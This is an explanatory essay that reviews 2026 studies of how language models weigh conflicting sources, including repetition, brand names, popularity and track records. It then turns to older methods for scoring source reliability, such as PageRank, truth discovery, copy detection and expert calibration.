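In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) made up both facts and sources to separate the effect of a source from what a model already knew. They started with 373 fictional people, buildings, products and other things, and changed one detail at a time to create 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about a single fact, such as a person's nationality. They attributed the tables to imaginary newspapers, government agencies, private individuals or social media users, and asked 13 models which value was right. The models came from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, and all were open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them.

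A model may favour an answer for reasons that have nothing to do with its source. The researchers therefore showed each pair without sources first, recorded the probability of answer A, and then added the sources. Their measure of source preference is the difference:

SP = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 55% without sources, and 70% when answer A comes from a government agency and answer B from a social media user. Its preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers averaged this difference over all the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders, since models also tend to favour an answer because of its position.

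All 13 models preferred a table with a named source to one labelled as having no source. Eleven preferred both kinds of institution (government agencies and newspapers) to both kinds of individual (private individuals and social media users). The combined ranking put government agencies first and newspapers second. All the models also tended to favour the newspaper with the larger circulation, or the account with more followers. Academic titles, age and gender made little difference.

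The researchers also asked the models directly which source was more credible. The answers usually matched the models' behaviour and expressed stronger preferences, but they contradicted it in 38 of 195 comparisons. Asking a model which sources it trusts is therefore an unreliable way to predict which it will follow.

The ranking is a sensible starting point for a fact like a date of birth, since a civil registry is probably more accurate than a stranger online. But because the sources were invented and had no track record, the experiment shows only that models favour kinds of source with a good reputation, not whether they favour reliable ones. The models also had to choose without reasoning first, and the developers of all four families have since released newer models.

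### Repetition

Schuster and colleagues then had a single government table contradict a social media answer that had some kind of numerical advantage. They arranged this in three ways:

| What the model saw on the social media side | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| The same table twice, under two users' names | 33.9 |
| One table, under both users' names | 6.2 |
| The same table twice, under one user's name | 30.0 |

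In the first arrangement, every model switched to the social media answer, possibly because a majority supported it. But the models kept the government's answer when the two users shared one table, and switched again when one user's table appeared twice. Their answers depended heavily on how many times the text appeared and hardly at all on how many people were behind it.

This is nearly backwards according to the independence argument, because a second copy from the same user adds no evidence, while a second user may add some. A model assigns a higher probability to a false claim about knuckles when many pretraining documents repeat it, and here repeating a claim in the prompt had the same effect. People similarly tend to find a statement more believable if they have met it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

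The researchers tried telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition. This helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. They then retrained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, using two copies of it. The first copy, the teacher, never changes. It sees each conflict without repetition, and its probabilities become the target. The second copy, the student, sees the same conflict both with and without a repeated table. Training minimises:

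L = 0.2 × D(teacher ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher ‖ student with repetition)

D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here between the two copies' probabilities. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's, and the second penalises the student for changing its answer when a table appears twice.

The student trained only on newspapers and private individuals, but the benefit carried over to government agencies and social media users. Training combined with a prompt about credibility cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55 in contests between a government agency and an unattributed table. The student kept 72.5% of the original preference for the agency.

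That is a good result for a modest amount of training, though it comes from one small model and very tidy tables. The student also inherits the teacher's ranking of sources, even if that ranking is wrong. The training rewards the student for ignoring duplicates, which is not the same as learning to tell a copy from an independent source that reports the same thing. A system that ignored independent sources along with the copies would lose some of its best evidence.

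### Popularity and reliability

To test whether models favour reliable sources, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, used 132 real news sites with reliability scores taken from a composite of existing ratings. They chose 22 sites for each combination of three levels of popularity and two levels of reliability, to separate the effect of reliability from that of popularity.

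The researchers ran about 670,000 trials on 13 models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and GPT-5. In each trial, the model answered a question with a numerical answer, such as how many pupils Haiti had per teacher in 1984. They then told the model that a particular site had given a certain figure, and asked it to answer again. The site's figure was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3.

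Let P₁ be the model's first answer, P₂ its second, C the site's claim and T the truth. The size of the update is Δ = |P₁ − P₂|. Source discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and the site's reliability, so a model scores well if it moves further for better sites. Truth discernment is the rank correlation between Δ and the improvement on offer:

I = |P₁ − T| − |C − T|

Suppose the true number of pupils is 30 and the model first says 50. A claim of 30 offers an improvement of 20, so the model should move towards it. A claim of 60 offers an improvement of −10, because it is 10 further from the truth than the model's first answer.

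Across all models, the size of the update had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. The correlation with popularity was roughly twice as large, but both were tiny. Which site made the claim generally had little effect on the size of the update.

A correlation might understate how well models tell reliable sites from unreliable ones, because how far an answer moves also depends on the question and on how far the claim was from that answer. The researchers therefore also compared pairs of sites whose claims about the same question had the same degree of error. Models moved further for the more reliable site in 51% or 52% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%.

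Newer and larger models were better at truth discernment but not at source discernment. GPT-5 had the highest truth discernment, at 0.22, and kept 92% of its correct answers when a site contradicted them. But its source discernment was 0.032, compared with 0.06 for the older GPT-4o. Knowing more helps a model reject a wrong number whoever supplies it, and models made better use of outside claims on question sets where their first answers were more accurate. That knowledge doesn't help much when the model is ignorant of the subject, which is when the source matters most.

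### Misjudging a source, or ignoring one's own judgement

A model could score badly because it doesn't know which sites are reliable, or because it doesn't use what it knows. To separate these causes, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked models to rate each site before they updated. The ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 with the actual scores. The size of the models' updates had a correlation of 0.46 with their own ratings, but only 0.089 with the actual scores. So the models misjudged some sites and also followed their own judgement only loosely.

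Asking for a rating first did improve source discernment, even if 0.089 is still low. Other instructions helped with other things:

- Asking the model to check whether its first answer was correct made it better at keeping correct answers.
- Asking it to reason step by step improved two of the measures concerned with truth.
- Asking it to combine old and new evidence like a Bayesian improved source discernment, but it then changed its answers too readily and abandoned more correct ones.

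In the basic prompt, the model has only the user's word that the site made the claim. The researchers got similar results from GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini with prompts that said a web search had confirmed the claim, or that showed the claim as a search result. A more serious limitation is that each site had one score covering all subjects. A newspaper's rating may be a poor guide to whether it has the right number of pupils in Haiti, so a model has some reason to give the newspaper's name little weight on such a question.

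### The influence of a familiar name

Outlet names matter much more when the task is to choose between articles. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 mostly small models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model was shown two news stories with the same meaning but different outlets' names, and was asked which had the higher journalistic standards. A model that judged only the content would have had no preference for any outlet. Several models had strong preferences, especially the larger ones, and the models with strong preferences largely agreed with one another.

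These preferences depended on the subject, as a sensible reader's would. Models chose a paper labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time when the papers were about health, but 19% when they were about computer vision.

The researchers then used real coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that collects left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles on the same story. Most models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets. When the researchers swapped the outlets' names, the models' choices shifted with the names, and right-leaning articles were chosen more often under the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. Telling the models not to be biased towards any source had little effect, and sometimes strengthened the preference. It may work better to tell a model what to look for. When GPT-4.1 nano was told to look for low prices among Amazon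 sellers, it chose the cheapest 70% of the time, up from 48.4%.

Some of these preferences may be justified, since outlets differ in accuracy. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Brand-as-Memory*, compared models' preferences with professional ratings. They took screenshots of news articles, changed only the masthead, and asked vision-language models, which read images as well as text, whether the source was credible. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's ranking of eight outlets had a correlation of 0.88 with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses news publishers. The model ranked *The New York Times* first and the *National Enquirer* last. Its main error was ranking the *Daily Mail* above the *Daily Mirror*, the reverse of the raters' order. With only eight outlets, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.26 to 1.

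Liao and Cao also varied the articles, giving some proper sourcing and others obvious warning signs. The masthead affected the model's verdict about 1.8 times as much as the content did. Their question was about the source, and one bad article doesn't make a good newspaper unreliable, so this doesn't necessarily show the brand overriding the evidence, as they describe it. The correlation of 0.88 is more informative, because it suggests that models can recognise famous outlets' reputations quite well. The weak results on the 132 news sites therefore probably come partly from obscure sites and partly from models not applying what they know.

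### Choosing sources in real searches

Experimenters usually give a model two or three labelled claims. In a real search, the model writes the query, gets a page of mixed results and decides what to use. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) studied this whole process with 12 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The models searched the live web for products, hotels and academic papers in response to 4,822 requests.

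The researchers compared results from different websites that met the same requirements, and rotated the order so that each appeared in every position. Every model preferred some websites and avoided others. Ten of the 12 models favoured Booking.com, while half avoided Expedia, which offers much the same service.

They then looked at pairs in which one item met one more of the user's requirements than the other. When the worse item came from a site the model preferred and the better one from a site it tended to avoid, models that picked only one item picked the worse one 68% of the time (the median across models and subjects). They picked the worse one 2% of the time when the sites were reversed and 19% of the time when both sites were neutral.

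Hiding the site's name weakened the preference, and putting a preferred site's name on an item made models choose it more often. The researchers also found that a model can learn to favour a site during preference training if the better item comes from that site more often than not. That shortcut works as long as the site stays better. Giving models the details that a listing left out, or warning them about preconceptions, reduced the preference.

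*Answer Bubbles* (2026), an audit of finished products, found that ChatGPT's search feature drew 27.3% of its sources from encyclopaedias and other reference works, against about 10% for both ordinary Google results and Google's AI Overviews. ChatGPT cited Wikipedia in 49% of queries, compared with 28% for AI Overviews. The model may give more weight to edited sources, but the search index behind each product also affects which sources it cites and could explain the difference.

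Other audits assess the quality of the sources that the products cite. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) covers 7,583 of Google's summaries and uses the same reliability ratings as Ashkinaze and colleagues, so it leaves out unrated websites. In *SourceBench*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026) scored 3,996 cited sources for qualities such as accuracy, objectivity and accountability. A citation shows that a system selected a page to display, but not how much the page changed the answer. A system could cite a good encyclopaedia while taking its conclusion from a forum.

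### Tests of newer models

The strongest evidence that models can use a track record comes from *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026). The researchers wrote 500 scenarios and tested 13 models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Kimi-K2.6. In one test, two sources contradicted each other. One had been right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8. The researchers asked the model which source had the better record and, separately, asked it to choose between the two reports. Then they swapped the records to see whether the model's choice changed.

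If nothing else separates the reports and only two answers are possible, the model should always follow the better source. A source that is right half the time on such questions is no better than a coin, so its report leaves the odds alone, while the other source's report multiplies them by 7. These are some of the results on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios:

| Model | Identified the better source | Change in choice after the swap (points) |
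|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 |

All six models could tell which source had done better. GPT-6 Sol followed that source every time, while Qwen3.8-27B ignored the difference. Ashkinaze and colleagues found the same gap between judging a source and using that judgement, but GPT-6 Sol's result shows that a language model can avoid it. However, GPT-6 Sol was given the record as a simple count, so the result doesn't show that it knows which of 132 news sites to believe.

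The test's results on repetition are more encouraging. Repeating a report changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 2.0 points, and having a second speaker pass on the same observation changed them by 5.7, compared with 58.7 when the second speaker had a separate observation. Unlike the tables used by Schuster and colleagues, the scenarios make clear where each report came from, so these results may reflect clearer information as much as a better model. GPT-5.4, which barely used the records, also responded strongly to independent observations.

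The researchers reworded the prompt for three Qwen models. In Qwen3.5-27B, restating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect of the swap from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organising the facts by source and adding a general rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4 points. The records still did not affect the 9-billion-parameter Qwen's decisions.

Models can fail in the same way with the content of a claim. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested six models, including three Claude 4.5 models and GPT-5.4, on invented workplace conversations in which four sources gave different estimates. In one, an analyst said that 49% of customers had stayed, with an absurdly narrow margin of error from 48.97% to 49.03%, while the others put the figure at around 82%. Nearly every model spotted the problem when asked to review such a claim by itself. But in the conversation,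 Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the range suspicious and still estimated 52–55%. Across the experiment, impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones.

Prompting a model to check statistics can make it somewhat more discerning, although Pradhan and Goley conclude that such prompts produce only blanket scepticism. They scored an analyst's influence from 0, when the model matched the other sources, to 1, when it matched the analyst. For Claude Opus 4.5, an instruction to verify the numbers lowered the influence of impossible statistics by 0.24 and of valid ones by only 0.05. Honest analysts therefore still lost some influence, and not every model showed this discernment.

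### Following worthless hints

Small models can be much worse at discounting unreliable sources. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave multiple-choice questions to three reasoning models with two or three billion parameters, and added a line saying that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain answer was right. In Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, the dog's opinion raised the natural log-odds of that answer by at least 2 on average. A shift of 2 raises an answer's probability from 25% to about 71%.

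They then told these two models how accurate the hints were. Suppose a predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. By Bayes' theorem, its hint should change the log-odds by:

log(3r / (1 − r))

At 25% accuracy, which is chance with four options, the shift should be zero. Below that, the hint is evidence against the hinted answer, so the shift should be negative. Both models moved towards the hinted answer at 25%, and did so even when the prompt said that the predictor was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have added 5.89 to the shift, but it added 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma.

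The models moved away from an answer when a professor said it was wrong, but they moved slightly towards hints from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". An explicit warning about a quoted web page reduced the page's influence without removing it. The researchers suggest that training may have rewarded following hints in general, and they reproduced a similar effect in a toy model.

Large models may behave differently. *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (2026) reports a preliminary test of six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using Werewolf, a game in which some players secretly work against the rest. The models became more suspicious of a player when someone they trusted accused that player, and less suspicious when they distrusted the accuser. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B partly discounted unreliable sources, giving a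 figure from an unreliable source 82% of full weight and one from a reliable source 99%. Gemma 3 27B initially gave both full weight.

### How far should a good record extend?

Reliability depends on the domain, so a system also has to decide how far to trust a source outside the domain where it has proved reliable. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, tested how models do this with an imaginary village where two men forecast each week whether the river will rise or fall. Over 20 weeks, one is right 18 times and the other 10 times. Each then offers explanations of local events, such as a summer fever that might come from the goat pens or from the spirits of the burial ground. Guan measured how much more probability a model assigned to an explanation when the better forecaster endorsed it.

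The six models tested were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3.5-27B and Llama 3.3 70B. All of them gave more weight to the better forecaster about the river, by between 15.5 and 41.1 points. On natural causes, Llama barely favoured him, but the other five still did by 18.2 to 30.3 points. On spiritual causes, no model favoured him by more than 5.8 points.

A low starting point explains some of this, but not all of it. The models gave spiritual explanations a probability of 7% or less when nobody endorsed them. If they gave a forecaster's record full weight, an endorsement from someone who is right 18 times in 20 would multiply the odds by 9, raising a claim from 4% to about 27%. Guan also told the models that they were lifelong residents of a village where spirits exist, which made the spiritual explanations far more plausible before any endorsement. Haiku, Sonnet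 and GPT-5 still gave the better forecaster an advantage of 25 to 27 points on natural causes and only 5 to 9 on spiritual ones. The gap disappeared in Qwen, so a low starting point probably caused it there.

A limit like this makes sense when whatever made the source successful wouldn't help with the new question. Someone who predicts the river by reading a marked post has shown that he observes carefully, which might help him notice that fever follows the goats but gives him no obvious access to spirits. By this reasoning, though, some models trusted him too much about the goats. DeepSeek gave him about the same advantage on natural causes (30.3 points) as on the river (29.2), although forecasting water levels is very different from tracing a disease.

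Every model also gave less weight to what the forecaster said about natural causes when he credited his success to a river spirit instead of the marked post, even though his record was identical. That is defensible, because a man who misunderstands his own success may be poor at explaining other things. In the village where spirits exist, crediting the spirit should make him more believable about spirits. Sonnet's results clearly fit that pattern, as the forecaster's advantage on spiritual causes rose from 3.0 points to 14.4.

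The limit is harder to defend when it depends on vocabulary. In another of Guan's experiments, models rated the credibility of meaningless statements attributed to a physicist or a spiritual leader. They mostly found the spiritual leader more credible when the statements used New Age language, and the physicist more credible when the same sentences used words like "entropy" instead. Since the statements were meaningless, the models were matching speakers to a style.

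If a counsellor has correctly predicted which clients would relapse, the woman whose brother gambles has good reason to believe him about whether a loan would end up at the casino. She has less reason to adopt his view of what she owes her brother, because he could have predicted relapses just as well with a quite different view of family duty. None of these researchers tested how models treat a record in that situation. The nearest case is another experiment by Bian and colleagues, who showed ChatGPT arguments on debating topics such as whether e-sports belong in the Olympics. ChatGPT's answers moved further towards an opinion when it was written up as a speech or a research paper than when it appeared in a tweet or a forum post, although the format is hardly evidence on a question like that.

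## Can a source's reliability be computed from its record?

GPT-6 Sol always followed the better source when Zhang and colleagues told it how many earlier reports each source had got right. Hardly any websites have such a count, and Goldman's novice would struggle to compile one. Researchers have instead tried to compute reliability from a source's links, its claims, its answers to test questions or other people's opinions of it.

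### Links

In 1998 Sergey Brin and Larry Page, the founders of Google, described PageRank, which scores a web page by the links that point to it. A link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score, and for less if that page links to many others. In a web of N pages, the score of page p is:

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

The sum runs over every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on q. The formula describes an imaginary reader who clicks a random link on the current page with probability d, usually 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random page. A page's score is the share of time the reader spends there.

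Suppose the web has only three pages. A celebrity magazine and its fan club link to each other, a clinic links to the magazine, and neither links to the clinic. Solving the three equations gives the magazine a score of 0.49, the fan club 0.46 and the clinic 0.05. The fan club scores well with a single link because that link comes from the magazine. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the clinic's medical advice is correct.

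People sometimes link to pages because they trust them, so a link may be weak evidence of reliability. But they also link to pages that amuse or annoy them. PageRank therefore measures a kind of popularity in which links from popular pages count for more.

### Scoring claims and sources together

We could easily score sources if we knew which claims were true, and choose between claims if we knew which sources were reliable, but truth discovery methods start with neither piece of information. TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu published in 2007, begins by giving every source the same trust score. It gives claims a high score if trusted sources make them, then raises the trust scores of sources whose claims scored well, and repeats both steps until the scores barely change.

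In TruthFinder, a source's trust t is the average score of its claims. A claim's basic score is 1 − Π(1 − t), where the product runs over the sources that make the claim. This is the chance that at least one of them is right if they make mistakes independently. For example, two sources with a trust of 0.9 give a claim a score of 0.99. The full method then adjusts a claim's score based on other claims that support or contradict it.

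Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015), in *Data Fusion*, give an example small enough to work by hand. Three sites list the employers of five computer scientists, and only site A has them all right:

| Scientist | Site A | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT |
| DeWitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
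| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington |

A simpler scoring rule than TruthFinder's makes the arithmetic easier. A claim's score is the total trust of the sites that make it divided by the total trust of all three sites. A site's trust is still the average score of its claims.

In the first round each site has a trust of 1. Two of the three sites place Stonebraker at MIT, so that claim scores 0.67 and Berkeley scores 0.33. The majority answers for DeWitt and Halevy also score 0.67, the answer for Bernstein scores 1, and the three answers for Carey tie at 0.33. Site A's new trust is (0.67 + 0.67 + 1 + 0.33 + 0.67)/5 = 0.67. Site B gets 0.60 and site C gets 0.53.

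In the second round the total trust is 1.80, and the tie over Carey breaks, with UC Irvine scoring 0.67/1.80 = 0.37, AT&T 0.33 and BEA 0.30. The correct answers for DeWitt and Halevy rise to 0.70. Trust in site A rises to 0.69 and in site B to 0.61, while trust in site C falls to 0.51. The method has put the sites in the right order and found all five employers without being given any answers. This worked because the sites tended to agree on correct answers and to make different errors.

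Dong and colleagues use a more exact rule, which gives a source with accuracy A the weight nA/(1 − A), where n is the number of possible wrong answers. If there are five, a source that is right 97% of the time has a weight of 162, one that is right 60% of the time has 7.5, and one that is right 40% of the time has 3.3. Even the last source adds some support to its answer, because its errors would be divided among five wrong answers. If sites A, B and C have those accuracies, the chance that Carey works at UC Irvine is about 92%.

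### Copied claims

Suppose the example has two more sites. Site D copies everything from site C, and site E does the same but changes Stonebraker's employer to Microsoft. Most of the five sites are now wrong about DeWitt, Carey and Halevy. The simple method gives site C a trust of 0.68 and site A 0.52 after one round, and 0.73 and 0.50 after two. Repeating the calculation makes the mistake worse because the copies raise the score of site C's claims, which then raises trust in the copies.

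Dong and colleagues look for shared mistakes to detect copying. A question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so two careful sites will often agree on the right answer but rarely choose the same wrong one by chance.

Suppose two sites are each right 80% of the time, every question has ten possible wrong answers, and a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other site. If the sites are independent, they will both be right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 0.4%. If one copies the other, those figures rise to 76.8% and 16.1%. Each right answer they share multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, while each wrong answer they share multiplies them by about 40. Each question on which they differ divides the odds by five.

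Sites C and D share three wrong answers. Sites A and B also agree on three of the five scientists, but all three answers are right, and Dong and colleagues calculate a 92% chance that the two are independent. Their method reduces a suspected copier's vote to the part that is probably its own. If a site certainly copies 80% of its answers, its vote counts for a fifth of what it otherwise would. The method has to make this correction from the first round, because otherwise the answers of a source with many copies will win the early rounds, and the errors it shares with its copiers will appear true.

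They tested this on 24,364 listings from 877 bookshops on AbeBooks, an online marketplace, where shops often disagreed about who had written a book. The team checked the results against the covers of 100 books chosen at random:

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Allowing for each shop's accuracy | 79% |
| Allowing for copying | 83% |
| Allowing for both | 87% |
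| Allowing for both, and for similar spellings | 89% |

The difference between 87% and 89% is only two books, but the improvement over voting is well supported. Majority voting and the method that allowed for both accuracy and copying gave different answers for 143 books in the full collection. The method was correct for 119 of them and voting for 15.

Allowing for copying helped more than allowing for accuracy. The results are also another reason not to trust popular sources. Ten shops each seemed to have more than ten copiers. These ten shops were large, listing 460 books on average, compared with 28 for all shops, but a majority vote among them got only 58% of the books right.

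*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that copying is harder to detect when the source is accurate, because there are few shared mistakes to reveal it. It adds that sites may copy through an intermediary or all copy from the same third site. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compares twelve methods and warns that testing them against only a few known answers can bias the comparison.

A popular misconception causes more serious trouble. Dong and colleagues concentrate on sources that are more likely to give the true answer than any particular false one, but many sources don't meet that condition on knuckle cracking. If most sites say that it causes arthritis, the first round will give that claim a high score, and the sites that repeat it will gain trust. Copy detection won't help much, because the method will treat the error these sites share as true.

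### Knowledge-Based Trust

Bookshop listings come in a table, but most of the web is prose. In *Knowledge-Based Trust*, Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2015) at Google extended truth discovery to billions of web pages. They used 16 programs to extract three-part facts from the pages, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA).

These programs make many mistakes. A program might look for the phrase "the president of" and record whatever follows as the person's nationality, which is wrong when the person runs a company. Such mistakes were far more common than false statements on the pages, so a simple method would often have counted a program's error against the site.

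The team illustrates the solution with eight pages and five programs. Four of the pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan, and two don't mention it. But the programs produce 12 reports of each nationality, some of them wrong, so counting reports gives a tie. Three of the programs mostly agree. The other two miss many statements, and they report Kenya on pages where the better programs found "USA" or nothing. A method that scores both the programs and the pages can infer that many of the Kenyan reports are extraction errors.

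The method repeats four steps:

1. Estimate whether each page really contains each claim, given how good the programs that reported it are.
2. Estimate which claims are true, given which pages contain them.
3. Update the accuracy of each page or site.
4. Update each program's scores for finding claims that are there and for reporting claims that aren't.

The team applied the method to 2.8 billion facts from more than two billion pages. It produced scores for only about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, because the rest had fewer than five facts that, by the method's estimate, the programs had extracted correctly. Starting the main version of the method with estimates based on Freebase, a large database of facts, reduced its squared error from 0.105 to 0.054. Freebase also supplied many of the answers used to measure the error, which may exaggerate the gain. Still, knowing some answers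 would plausibly help a method that otherwise depends on agreement among sources.

Knowledge-Based Trust scores had almost no relationship to PageRank across 2,000 randomly chosen websites. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% of websites by PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half by Knowledge-Based Trust. The researchers also checked a sample of facts from each of 100 random sites with trust scores above 0.9. They judged 85 of the sites trustworthy, and only 20 of those 85 had a PageRank above 0.5.

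But a high score may not mean much if the facts are easy. Twelve of the 100 sites had too many trivial facts, such as that a Hindi film is in Hindi. A site could earn a high score by listing actors' birthdays correctly and still give terrible advice about cancer, because advice rarely fits the three-part format. Dong and colleagues also had no way to detect copying across billions of pages, so the web version lacked the correction that had helped most with the bookshops.

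### Testing experts with known answers

Another approach is to test the sources. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known version, the classical model, in the 1980s. Organisations have used it to estimate risks from nuclear power, food poisoning and the volcano on Montserrat. Experts answer the organisation's questions and a set of seed questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts don't.

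For each question, an expert gives three numbers that they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of being above the true answer. One seed question, from a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

The analyst first scores calibration. On 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one answer below the lowest number, nine between the lowest and the middle, nine between the middle and the highest, and one above the highest. The score is a p-value, the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match these proportions at least as badly by chance. By the standard chi-square approximation, an expert with two answers below the range, two above it, and the rest evenly divided scores 0.62, while one with five below and five above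 scores about 0.0001.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also scores information, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight, but gives no weight to an expert whose calibration falls below a chosen threshold. The analyst then combines the experts' probability distributions for the real questions in proportion to their weights.

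*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 such studies, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts were so poorly calibrated that a conventional test at the 5% level would reject their probabilities as inaccurate. Organisations had already selected these people for their expertise, so credentials alone didn't guarantee that they knew how uncertain to be.

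An earlier analysis, *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of 33 studies when researchers tested them on the same questions that had set the weights. Because that test favors performance weights, Cooke and colleagues used 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to compare them with equal weights, repeating this with different splits. Performance weights still did better in 42 of the 49 studies. Their average calibration was a little worse than equal weights' (0.43 against 0.54), but they gave considerably narrower ranges.

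*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that earlier tests judged the method by the same score it uses to choose weights, the product of calibration and information. Testing on held-back questions doesn't remove that objection. Cooke and colleagues partly answer it by also measuring how close the predictions came to the truth, which neither calibration nor information directly rewards, but they did not hold back questions for this comparison.

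The simplest method, averaging the experts' middle estimates, typically produced an error 1.65 times as large as performance weighting did, and 1.46 times as large as combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights did. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining them as distributions. Weighting the experts by performance reduced the error by only about another 12%. For the salmonella question, the average of 48 middle estimates was 533, while both ways of combining the distributions gave answers close to 200.

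High scores might also reflect luck. To check, the researchers shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, giving each imaginary expert a random mixture of real experts' answers. If the experts differed only by luck, about half the original panels should have had an average calibration above the middle of their shuffled results. Of the 49 panels, 42 did. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck alone might explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of panels.

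Short tests can give unstable weights. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, analysts recalculated the experts' weights using different sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight in at least one set, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to 100%, depending on which three questions were left out. Related questions are another problem, because one misunderstanding about ice could cause an expert to get several answers wrong. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) proposes a correction for this.

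### Finding a correct minority without a record

Sometimes nobody has a record, and there is only one question to answer. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes asking people for their answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. The method picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

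One example is the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes because they know it is a large, historic city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. The people who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg and that many others don't know this. Both groups therefore predict many yes votes, and fewer people say yes than predicted.

Weighting votes by confidence wouldn't reliably solve this. Prelec and colleagues prove it with an idealised example that compares Philadelphia with Columbia, which really is the capital of South Carolina. Everyone in the example reasons perfectly from what they know:

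| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of yes voters in their answer | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of no voters in their answer | 83% | 83% |
| Yes votes that yes voters predict | 86% | 50% |
| Yes votes that no voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence are identical, so no method that uses only those can get both questions right. The predictions differ because people know that a false impression about Philadelphia would be widespread. The average predicted yes vote for Philadelphia is two-thirds of 86% plus one-third of 71%, or 81%. Only 67% vote yes, so "no" wins because it has more support than people expected.

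Across 490 real questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It made 48% fewer on state capitals but only 14% fewer on general knowledge questions. In the general knowledge test, most people had predicted fairly even votes, which left less room for the actual votes to differ from the predictions.

The tests also included art prices. Few paintings sell for more than $30,000, so people reasonably guess low when they don't recognise one. When a painting was worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, and a majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The method effectively lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%.

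In theory, the method is guaranteed to pick the best answer given the evidence people have, so it can't correct evidence that misleads everyone. The proof also assumes that people know how common each answer would be if it were true and if it were false. If most people don't know how common a fringe belief is, the method could pick that belief. Suppose 10% of people think a secret society controls the weather and correctly predict that 10% will agree, while everyone else has barely heard of the idea and predicts 2%. The average prediction is 2.8%, below the actual 10%, so the secret society is surprisingly popular and the method picks it.

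Few web pages include predictions of other people's answers, but some contain something similar. A page that begins "contrary to popular belief" shows that its author knows the common answer and rejects it, as the people who had heard of Harrisburg did, but conspiracy theorists also write this way.

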